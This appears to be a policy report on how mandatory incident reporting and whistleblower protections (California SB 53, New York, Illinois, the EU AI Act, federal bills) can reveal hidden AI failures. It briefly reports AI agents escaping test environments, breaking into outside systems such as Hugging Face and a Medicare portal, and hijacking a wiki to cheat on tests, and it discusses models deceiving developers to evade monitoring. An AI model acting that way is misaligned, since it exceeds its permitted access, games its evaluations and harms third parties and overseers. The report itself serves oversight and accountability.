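# Reporting Duties and Insider Disclosure as Ways to Reveal Hidden AI Failures

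## What a hidden AI failure is and how one comes to light

A hidden AI failure is a safety problem that at least one person in an organisation knows about, or could find in its records, but that regulators and the public don't know about. The companies that build the most capable AI models hold most of the evidence of how those models go wrong, in test transcripts, activity logs and staff discussions. They publish some of it, and two kinds of law can bring out more. One creates a reporting duty, which requires an organisation to tell an authority about specified events in its own operations. The other protects insider disclosure, in which an employee, contractor or former employee passes on information about a failure to a manager, an authority, the press or the public.

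Reporting duties and whistleblower protections both existed before general-purpose AI. US drug companies have had to report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration since 1962 (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, 2025), and the Whistleblower Protection Act has covered many federal employees since 1989. The law on general-purpose AI is much newer. In July 2025, Wei and Heim found only two jurisdictions with a reporting mandate, China and the European Union (*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). California and other US states have since added their own.

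### Four kinds of hidden failure

Sometimes nobody knows about a hidden failure, and the evidence sits unread in the company's files. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The earliest break-in happened in April 2026, and nobody at the company noticed any of them until it reviewed 141,006 test runs in July.

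In other cases, a few employees know about the failure but do not pass it on. This may have happened when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took over a German wiki. The activity ended abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses looked at the site. Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers took this as a sign that employees had found the agents and shut them down. The researchers inferred this from web traffic, which does not show how far up the company anyone reported the problem.

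A third kind is the failure that leadership knows about and withholds. In April 2023 OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board that a hacker had got into an internal forum and taken details of the company's technology, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, when anonymous sources spoke to The New York Times, according to Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*. (This was a failure of security around the models and did not involve anything a model did.)

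Finally, a company may disclose a failure but understate it, so that part of it stays hidden. Whether this happened in Australia in September 2026 is disputed. OpenAI said its model had reached aggregate statistics and internal file names in a government Medicare portal. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the model had also written files to an internal server. Investigators were still examining his claim when Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) appeared.

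One failure can pass through several of these states. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) lists the Medicare case among the incidents that OpenAI did not know about for months. The case therefore began as a failure nobody had recognised and may have ended as an understated one.

These distinctions determine who can reveal a failure. If nobody has recognised it, the company has nothing to report and employees have nothing to disclose, unless the law also requires the company to look for failures. If only a few engineers know, a reporting duty on the company works only if their knowledge reaches the people who file reports. If leadership is withholding the failure, a reporting duty makes that illegal, but someone still has to find out. If the company reports the failure but understates it, a regulator who counts reports will record the report as a success.

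### The two routes and the choices within each

Gailmard and colleagues divide the people and organisations that submit reports into mandated reporters, who must report by law, and voluntary reporters, who may choose to. A mandated reporter's duty depends on the trigger, the legal test for whether an event must be reported. Lawmakers usually set the trigger at serious harm, which leaves out most of what goes wrong. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents had harmed nobody and fewer than 1% had caused major harm. But a very low trigger can overwhelm an agency with reports of little use.

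Voluntary systems can pick up those lesser events, if people use them. The best-known is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. It is run by NASA rather than the aviation regulator, which, with some exceptions, cannot use the reports to punish anyone. When the US railway regulator copied the design, only 23 of some 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because the developers compete hard and have so far shared little about their models.

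Whether to disclose the reporter's identity and whether to disclose the report's contents are separate choices. The reporter's identity may be public, known only to the body that receives the report, or known to nobody. As for the contents, California publishes the data breach reports that companies send it, while the aviation system releases only anonymised versions. A confidential report can inform an authority without informing the public.

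An insider's main choice is whom to tell. Telling a manager may get the problem fixed, but the failure will still be hidden in the sense used here. An authority can investigate and may be able to compel the company to act. The press can inform the public but usually can't demand the company's records. News of OpenAI's 2023 breach went through more than one of these channels. Fortune (2024) reported that the company's leaders had already told the board about the breach when Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI programme manager, sent it a memo about weak security. The public learned of the breach only from the anonymous sources, some fifteen months after the staff meeting.

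Whom an insider tells also affects what protection they get. A disclosure is protected if the law forbids retaliation for it, such as dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or loss of equity. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observes that protection tends to depend on whether the subject qualifies and whether the person followed the prescribed procedure. Many existing laws cover only disclosures of illegal conduct. An employee who reveals that a company released a model in breach of its own safety policy may therefore have no protection if the release was dangerous but legal.

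The routes overlap more than their definitions suggest. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for people who work in the industry, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians, so insiders can also disclose through a government reporting system. This report distinguishes the routes by whether the organisation or a person acting on their own account discloses the failure.

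### What "better" could mean

The most obvious measure is the capture rate, the share of all failures of a given kind that a route brings to an authority or the public. Epidemiologists call this sensitivity. *The Czech Surveillance System for Invasive Pneumococcal Disease, 2008-2013* calculates it as reported cases divided by the estimated true number. Rates vary considerably, even under legal duties and with events that are hard to miss. An estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's systems. Norwegian employers must report deaths at work, but the labour inspectorate had registered only 70% of the deaths that *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) found by combining four registers.

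Speed also matters, both in noticing a failure and in then telling someone about it. Anthropic took about three months to notice the three break-ins, which it identified on 24 July, and another six days to disclose them publicly, on 30 July. Legal deadlines tend to cover only the time between noticing a failure and reporting it. The US cyber-incident law of 2022, for instance, gives companies 72 hours from when they become aware. A company that looks less carefully becomes aware later but can still meet such a deadline every time.

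A route that produces many reports may also produce wrong ones, and totals can hide this. Gjertsen and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of two Norwegian registers of tuberculosis deaths whose totals agreed well. When researchers matched the individual records, they found that one register had missed about a third of the deaths and wrongly included about as many. Anonymous reports are harder to check because an authority cannot easily go back to the source with questions.

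The last measure is whether correction follows. Bommasani and colleagues stress that transparency does not by itself guarantee accountability or redress. Correction is harder to observe than a report, but researchers can sometimes look for its effects. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average. Researchers can do this kind of study without knowing how many breaches occurred.

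### The missing total

Calculating a capture rate requires the total number of failures, and nobody has that number for hidden AI failures. A regulator can count the reports it receives and a newspaper can count its sources, but neither knows what share of the failures these represent. A rise in reports could mean that more is going wrong or that companies have become more candid. Deaths at work leave traces in several places, such as death certificates and insurance claims, but an AI failure may leave a trace only in the developer's own logs. When Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the three organisations that Claude broke into, and neither had noticed the break-in.

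Biologists face the same difficulty with fish, and in the 1890s the Danish scientist Johannes Petersen found a way to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord. You mark the fish in one catch, release them and catch some more. The share of marked fish in the second catch is an estimate of the share of the fjord's plaice that were in the first catch. Since the 1940s statisticians have used this capture-recapture method to estimate numbers of people, with two overlapping lists in place of two catches.

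Here is how it would work for AI failures, with invented numbers. Suppose that over some period reporting duties reveal 20 failures and insiders reveal 15, and that 5 failures appear on both lists. Of the 15 failures that insiders revealed, then, companies also reported 5, or one third. If companies report one third of all failures, their 20 reports imply a total of 60:

20 × 15 / 5 = 60

| Invented numbers | On the insider list | Not on the insider list | Total |
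|---|---|---|---|
| On the duty list | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Not on the duty list | 10 | 30 (estimate) | 40 (estimate) |
| Total | 15 | 45 (estimate) | 60 (estimate) |

The two lists contain 30 different failures, so the estimate implies another 30 that neither route has revealed. Multiplying the number of failures found only by duties by the number found only by insiders, then dividing by the overlap, gives the same figure directly (15 × 10 / 5 = 30). *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses this form to estimate how many deaths were missing from both official and church records. On the invented numbers, duties would have a capture rate of 33%, insiders 25%, and the two together 50%.

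The method can work well on real data. Gjertsen and colleagues took the 171 deaths in the labour inspectorate's register and the 141 in the mortality register, with 98 in both, and estimated a total of 171 × 141 / 98 = 246, the same number they found by searching all four registers. This match makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is, since a second pair of registers gave 265, and any death missing from all four would put the true figure above 246.

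A Swedish study comes closer to comparing companies with insiders. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries* (Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues, 2021) compared 70,063 injuries in the official register, to which employers must report, with 44,075 that employees themselves had reported to an insurer. Both lists included 31,189 of the same injuries. The researchers estimated that another 13,522 were on neither list (the basic two-list formula, applied to these totals, gives about 16,000). By either estimate, the employers' list included about seven in ten of all injuries and the employees' list somewhat under half.

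All of this assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a failure's presence on one does not change its chance of being on the other. *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) calls this assumption impossible to verify in this setting. Checking it would require knowing the number of cases on neither list, which is the unknown quantity.

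There is good reason to doubt this for AI failures. An insider has little cause to risk a career over something the company has already reported, so insiders may mostly disclose what companies leave out. The overlap would then be small for a reason unrelated to the total number of failures, and dividing by it would give too high an estimate. In the invented example, the true total could be only 40. Companies report 20 of these failures. Insiders disclose 5 of those 20 and 10 of the 20 that companies left out, so they are twice as likely to disclose an unreported failure as a reported one. The lists look the same as before, and the formula still gives 60, which is 50% too high. If the overlap fell to one failure, the formula would give 300. With no overlap, it gives no estimate, even though the two routes then complement each other perfectly.

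Lists can also overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low. A grave failure is more likely than a trivial one to reach both lists, and one disclosure can prompt another. OpenAI discussed the German wiki in public only after Reuters had reported on it, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure*. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) notes that counts of human rights abuses usually err in this direction. The Swedish lists may too, because employers there learn of injuries from the employee, and a worker who fears reprisals may tell neither the employer nor the insurer. With AI failures both tendencies are plausible, and nobody can say in advance which would be stronger. Strictly, the invented counts of 20, 15 and 5 are compatible with any total of 30 or more.

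Analysts can partly address dependence between lists by sorting cases into groups, for example by severity, and assuming independence only within each group. They can also vary the assumed dependence and see how much the estimated total changes. Testing for dependence requires a third list, which is why *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources. For AI, the natural third list would come from inspections of a company's systems or records by auditors, evaluators or regulators it does not employ.

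Matching the two lists would still be hard, because someone has to decide whether a confidential report and an anonymous tip describe the same event, and what counts as one event. For example, Anthropic's three incidents took place across six test runs, four of them against the same organisation. A more basic problem is that neither the duty list nor the insider list can include failures that nobody in the company has recognised, so no calculation from those lists can count them.

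## What AI law requires companies to report and which disclosures it protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, was the first US law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. It requires developers of very large models to report certain incidents to the state and forbids them to retaliate against certain employees who disclose dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin. New York and Illinois have since copied most of its definitions.

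### What California developers must report

The reporting duty applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" and has extra obligations if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Developers must report only incidents involving models above the computing threshold. The Act encourages, but does not require, them to report incidents caused by their smaller models.

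A critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

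"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The definition excludes risks from information already publicly available in similar form, and a fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

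The duty to report mostly depends on harm that has already happened, a condition added late in the drafting. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing, lists the changes made to address opponents' concerns, including one that limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm. Near misses, which make up most of what hospital staff report, therefore mostly fall outside the duty.

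The exception is deception, which a developer may have to report before anyone is hurt. The model must have deceived its own developer, in a way that demonstrates a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to decide whether it did. A model that breaks into another company's systems without deceiving its own developer does not meet these conditions, so a break-in like the one at the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 could be hard to classify as reportable if it injured nobody and cost less than $1 billion.

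A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that risk. The Act contains no general duty to look for incidents, but it indirectly requires large developers to do so, because each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it identifies critical safety incidents. Since the developer writes the framework itself, it largely decides how thoroughly it has to look.

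The report can be very short. It gives the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but the Act does not require it to do so, or to explain the cause or describe a remedy.

The penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. According to the committee's analysis, an earlier version set the maximum at $10 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is far less. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must also report incidents but faces no civil penalty under the Act if it doesn't.

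### Who may read the reports

Developers file their reports through an online portal that the public can also use, according to the agency's page on the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, SB 53's formal name. The agency must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Incident reports and disclosures that employees make under the Act are exempt from California's public records law. The agency or the attorney general may share either with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

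Large developers must also send the agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Companies often use a model internally before releasing it, so the state could learn of a danger from these summaries before any incident occurs. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. Earlier drafts would have required some of this information to be made public, and the committee's analysis lists the removal of that requirement among the concessions.

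The public is due to receive two annual reports, beginning on 1 January 2027. The emergency agency must produce an anonymised and aggregated report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' disclosures. Both reports go to the Legislature and the governor. Because there are so few frontier developers, the agency may have to leave out a good deal to keep a company anonymous.

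These two sets of totals will be the closest thing in US law to the two lists that a capture-recapture estimate needs. Outsiders will not be able to make that estimate, because they cannot match individual events using totals alone. State officials who can see the underlying reports could match the events, although the Act does not require them to.

### Which employees California protects

SB 53 created a new protection for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. At a large company, this would include people on the safety and security teams but probably not most engineers, and it would not cover everyone who might see something go wrong. An earlier version also protected contractors, but the committee's analysis lists them among the groups dropped from the final bill.

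SB 53 protects covered employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a danger or violation, so an honest and reasonable mistake does not forfeit protection. The disclosure must go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. A frontier developer may not use a contract to prevent such a disclosure.

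The Act also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee who was dismissed, for example, must show that the disclosure was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can award the employee's legal fees and order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues.

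Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can disclose these matters anonymously. The company must update the employee each month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the disclosures with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. This makes it harder for middle managers to suppress a warning. Senior people will also know about the failure, so if they withhold it, the company's records may show that they knew.

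Employees outside the safety teams have to rely on an older provision, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, describes it as the most important existing protection for people at frontier AI companies. It covers every employee in the state who reports a suspected violation of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or to someone suitable inside the company. Like many older whistleblower laws, it does not cover reports of dangers that break no law.

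SB 53 somewhat reduces this weakness by giving companies more laws to break. A large developer that departs from its own published safety framework now violates state law. So does a developer that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff from the AI evaluation organisation METR, Kodama and Chen (2026) point out that any California-based employee can report such breaches under section 1102.5. An employee who reveals that a release breached the company's safety policy is therefore protected in California if the policy is part of the published framework and the disclosure goes to the right recipient.

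LawAI explains that federal law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. SB 53 protects a safety researcher from retaliation for warning the attorney general about a legal but catastrophic danger, but the researcher may not have this federal immunity if the warning includes confidential technical details.

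### Where the duty and the protections differ

The law can protect an employee who reports a danger before the company has to report anything. The employee needs a reasonable belief that the danger exists, while the company's duty begins when it discovers an incident, usually one that has already caused harm. But the danger usually has to be enormous for the employee to be protected, whereas a single injury can be enough to trigger the company's duty.

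Suppose people lose control of a model and it injures one technician. The developer has 15 days to tell the state. An engineer who calls the attorney general on the third day may have no protection, because the company has not yet missed its deadline and one injury is far below the catastrophic threshold. If the sixteenth day arrives with no report, the company has broken the law and any employee can safely tell a government agency so. (The engineer would be in a better position on the third day if the accident also broke some other law, such as a workplace safety rule.)

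Some employees can disclose a danger before the company has to report it as an incident. LawAI gives the example of a company that finds in testing that its model can be made to give extremely effective help with a biological weapon, and releases the model anyway. The company would have no critical safety incident to report until someone was hurt. A large developer would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment with the release, but the summary might be brief or flattering. Under SB 53, a safety tester could disclose the danger to the attorney general. A colleague in another department who saw the same results could do so only if they had reason to think the company had broken a law, for instance by misrepresenting the results.

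Some failures fall outside both the reporting duties and the disclosure protections. LawAI imagined a model that gives expert guidance on building conventional explosives for terrorist attacks. It was discussing an earlier draft of SB 53, but the gap remains in the final Act because conventional explosives are not among the weapons listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. If the model only supplied the instructions and a human carried out the attack, even a very large number of deaths might not qualify. California also does not require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights unless death, injury or catastrophic harm follows, although a security employee could disclose the theft with reasonable cause to believe that it created a catastrophic danger.

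The list of protected recipients omits the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that receives companies' incident reports. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who tells that office about a violation, but a covered employee who warns it of a catastrophic, legal danger appears to fall outside the wording of both provisions. Neither list includes journalists. The state can thus learn of a failure from the company or an employee, but neither the reporting duty nor the protections give the public a direct way to learn of it.

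### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, so neither state's duty to report critical safety incidents applies yet. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing one regulatory template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. The New York and Illinois laws therefore share the gaps in California's trigger.

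The most visible difference is that both new laws give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives 15 days. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also starts the reporting period sooner, when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company can't extend the deadline by saying it is still confirming what happened. From January, California's 15-day limit may matter little in practice, because a developer covered by all three laws will have to report to another state first.

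Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk explains that developers will report to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office will administer the law and share enforcement with the attorney general. Negotiations over the final version lowered the fines and removed the whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. AI employees will therefore have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

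Illinois did more for employees than California. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its pre-enactment text, protects the same narrow group of covered employees as California's law but also lets them report to the state emergency agency, which California's list oddly omits. More importantly, Illinois's general Whistleblower Act already protects any employee who tells a government agency or a supervisor about a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety, even if the danger is neither illegal nor catastrophic. The engineer who called on the third day about one injured technician would have a much stronger claim in Illinois.

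SB 315 also adds a sentence to that general Act forbidding retaliation against an employee for disclosing, in good faith, any violation of the new AI law. The Act's three main provisions specify who must receive the disclosure, such as a court, an agency or a supervisor, but the new sentence does not, and neither does an earlier addition about violations of a different state law. Read literally, the new sentence could protect an employee who tells a newspaper about an incident that the company failed to report. No court has had the chance to rule on this, and a judge might decide that the General Assembly did not intend it.

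Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It is the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's section on safety frameworks and transparency. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so an auditor would mainly encounter it through the developer's promises about identifying and responding to incidents.

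### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of events. Its safety rules for general-purpose AI apply to models made available in the EU and start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to track, document and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

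According to Kodama and Chen, the Code gives a company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The theft of model weights counts as a serious breach even if it injures no one, so a company would have to report some thefts in Europe that it could keep quiet about in California. The Code also requires much fuller reports than California does, with an analysis of the root cause, a description of the chain of events and a set of corrective measures. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send updates at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

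These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...". For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's limit for a single violation.

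Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. This duty is the part of the European scheme most at risk of delay, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. The proposal left Article 55's duties for the largest general-purpose models in place.

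Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act, and people whose work contracts come under EU law have been able to rely on it since August 2026. The directive protects contractors and former workers as well as employees. Under certain conditions, it also protects people who go to the press, for example when an authority has failed to act on an earlier report. The disclosure must concern a suspected breach of the Act, but a serious danger that a company has ignored may itself be a breach, because the Act obliges developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk.

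Signatories to the Code have also promised not to retaliate against anyone who gives authorities information about systemic risks learned through work for the company. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, runs an online tool for such disclosures. An engineer in San Francisco can also use the tool, but would probably be protected only by the company's promise, since the directive's protection depends on EU employment law.

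| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 (audits 2028) | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident, including major security breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on harm |
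| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and attorney general | European AI Office |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million | Civil fines, lower than first proposed | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Protected persons | Safety staff for catastrophic dangers; all employees for violations | No protection in the Act; general state law applies | Safety staff under the Act; all employees under general state law | Workers, contractors and former workers for breaches |

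### The federal proposals

No single federal law protects all private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries, such as railways and food processing, but not for AI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the main attempt to fill this gap, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. The bill would protect employees of AI companies who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to public health or safety, whether or not the company has broken a law. It would also stop companies from requiring employees to take retaliation disputes to private arbitration.

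The federal bill would therefore remove the catastrophic threshold that limits SB 53, a considerable change for AI company staff in California. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the bill's wording because federal employees have had a similar protection for decades, and courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. They suggest that most state laws other than New York's cover only reports of legal violations, but Illinois's general law is also an exception.

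In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. This version would also cover contractors nationwide, restoring a protection that California removed. Congress treats the defence bill as essential, so the amendment had a better chance of reaching a vote than a separate bill. It was still a proposal when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

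On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, and sought comments before any formal introduction, according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues in *US Federal*. The draft would require incident reporting and protect whistleblowers. It would also restrict state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A company might then answer to one national rule instead of several state ones.

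In July the two turned one part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements increase with the size of the developer and include independent audits and incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. A new under secretary at the Department of Commerce would receive the incident reports and license the outside auditors (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending there in September. After the Hugging Face break-in, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, pressed for the committee to take it up in September and for new language on containing AI models, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

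A narrower Senate bill followed in October. It would direct the secretary of defence to create reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The requirements would apply through government contracts, so they would not cover other developers.

The FRONTIER Act would have the larger effect on the state laws, since its sponsors want a single national standard for reporting catastrophic risk. SB 53 already does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. Section 1102.5 covers violations of both federal and state law, so it could still protect a California employee who revealed that a company had broken a new federal reporting duty.

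## The case for reporting duties

AI companies know far more than governments about how their models fail, and supporters of reporting duties want the law to narrow that gap. The gap exists even for dangers that companies discuss openly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2023 that advanced models could create biosecurity risks, but Gailmard and colleagues noted two years later that the internal studies behind the warning were still not public. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the gap matters more because experts and politicians still disagree about the risks. Records of real incidents could settle some of these disputes.

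### Advantages over voluntary disclosure

A company that volunteers information about a failure can be worse off than a competitor that keeps quiet. In July 2026 OpenAI published a summary of how its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to get the test's answers. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as such accounts are voluntary, the companies that give them will face more scrutiny than those that don't. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, expect developers to withhold information unless they know their competitors will be equally exposed. A duty that covers every developer gives them that assurance, provided someone enforces it.

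A duty also makes it harder for a company to break a promise to report failures, which is easy to make before any failure has happened. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, make a similar point about companies that promise to police their own staff. Once misconduct has happened, investigating and reporting it is expensive, so employees may doubt that the company will do it. Legal liability gives the company a reason to keep its promise.

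A reporting duty also makes each developer search its own records. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon alone invested $4 billion in Anthropic. An agency with so small a budget cannot search every developer's records itself. Bommasani and colleagues add that companies bear the cost of reporting only when something goes wrong. The agency still needs staff to read and investigate the reports, which can be expensive. They cite an estimate that handling mandatory cyber-incident reports will cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years.

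If every company has to answer the same questions, an agency can also compare the answers and notice when several developers have the same problem. Reporting duties can produce many reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in a central US database of medical product problems come from device manufacturers that are legally required to report. A company also has less discretion when an event triggers a report than when it periodically states the risks it thinks it faces, as US securities law requires. To judge risk from incident counts, however, the agency also needs usage figures, because ten incidents in a thousand tasks indicate a much higher risk than ten in a billion.

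Finally, a reporting duty depends less on one person's courage than insider disclosure does. An insider who goes to an authority may be risking a career, while filing a required report is an ordinary part of a compliance officer's job. The engineer who first notices the failure still has to tell someone, but if the law requires a report, raising the problem internally helps the employer obey the law. That should be easier than asking the employer to volunteer bad news.

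### When a company gains by reporting

None of this guarantees that a company will comply. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, set out an economic model of the choice. Someone who has done something harmful can report it and pay a penalty r, or stay silent and pay a larger penalty s if an authority finds out, which happens with probability p. They report if

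r ≤ p × s

In the model, the authority can save effort by setting a lower penalty for offenders who report themselves than for those it catches. Suppose the penalty for those it catches is $100 million and it catches one offender in five. An offender then loses $20 million on average. If the authority accepts $20 million from anyone who reports, misconduct is no more attractive than before, but the authority does not have to find those who come forward.

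An AI company faces a similar choice if r includes every cost of reporting, such as lost customers, lawsuits and a delayed release, and s includes everything it would lose if its concealment were discovered. If reporting a failure would cost it $20 million and discovery of a concealed failure would cost it $100 million, the company reports only when it thinks the chance of discovery is above 20% (20 / 100). If it puts the chance at 10%, it expects concealment to cost $10 million, so it doesn't report.

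California's maximum fine of $1 million would not change this choice by itself. If the fine were the only consequence of discovery, silence would cost at most $1 million even if discovery were certain, while reporting would cost $20 million. If the fine were added to the $100 million, it would lower the threshold only from 20% to 19.8%. The incentive to report therefore depends almost entirely on the chance of discovery and on wider consequences such as lawsuits and lost contracts.

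| Invented example | Cost of reporting | Loss if concealment is discovered | Company reports if discovery is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine and no other consequence | $20 million | $1 million | Never reports |
| Wider consequences, no fine | $20 million | $100 million | 20% |
| Wider consequences and a $1 million fine | $20 million | $101 million | 19.8% |
| Wider consequences and a $300 million fine | $20 million | $400 million | 5% |
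| Wider consequences, no fine, cheaper reporting | $10 million | $100 million | 10% |

The $300 million in the fourth row is the EU's maximum fine for a company with $10 billion in turnover. A fine that large changes the decision, but a company that estimates a 3% chance of discovery would still stay silent.

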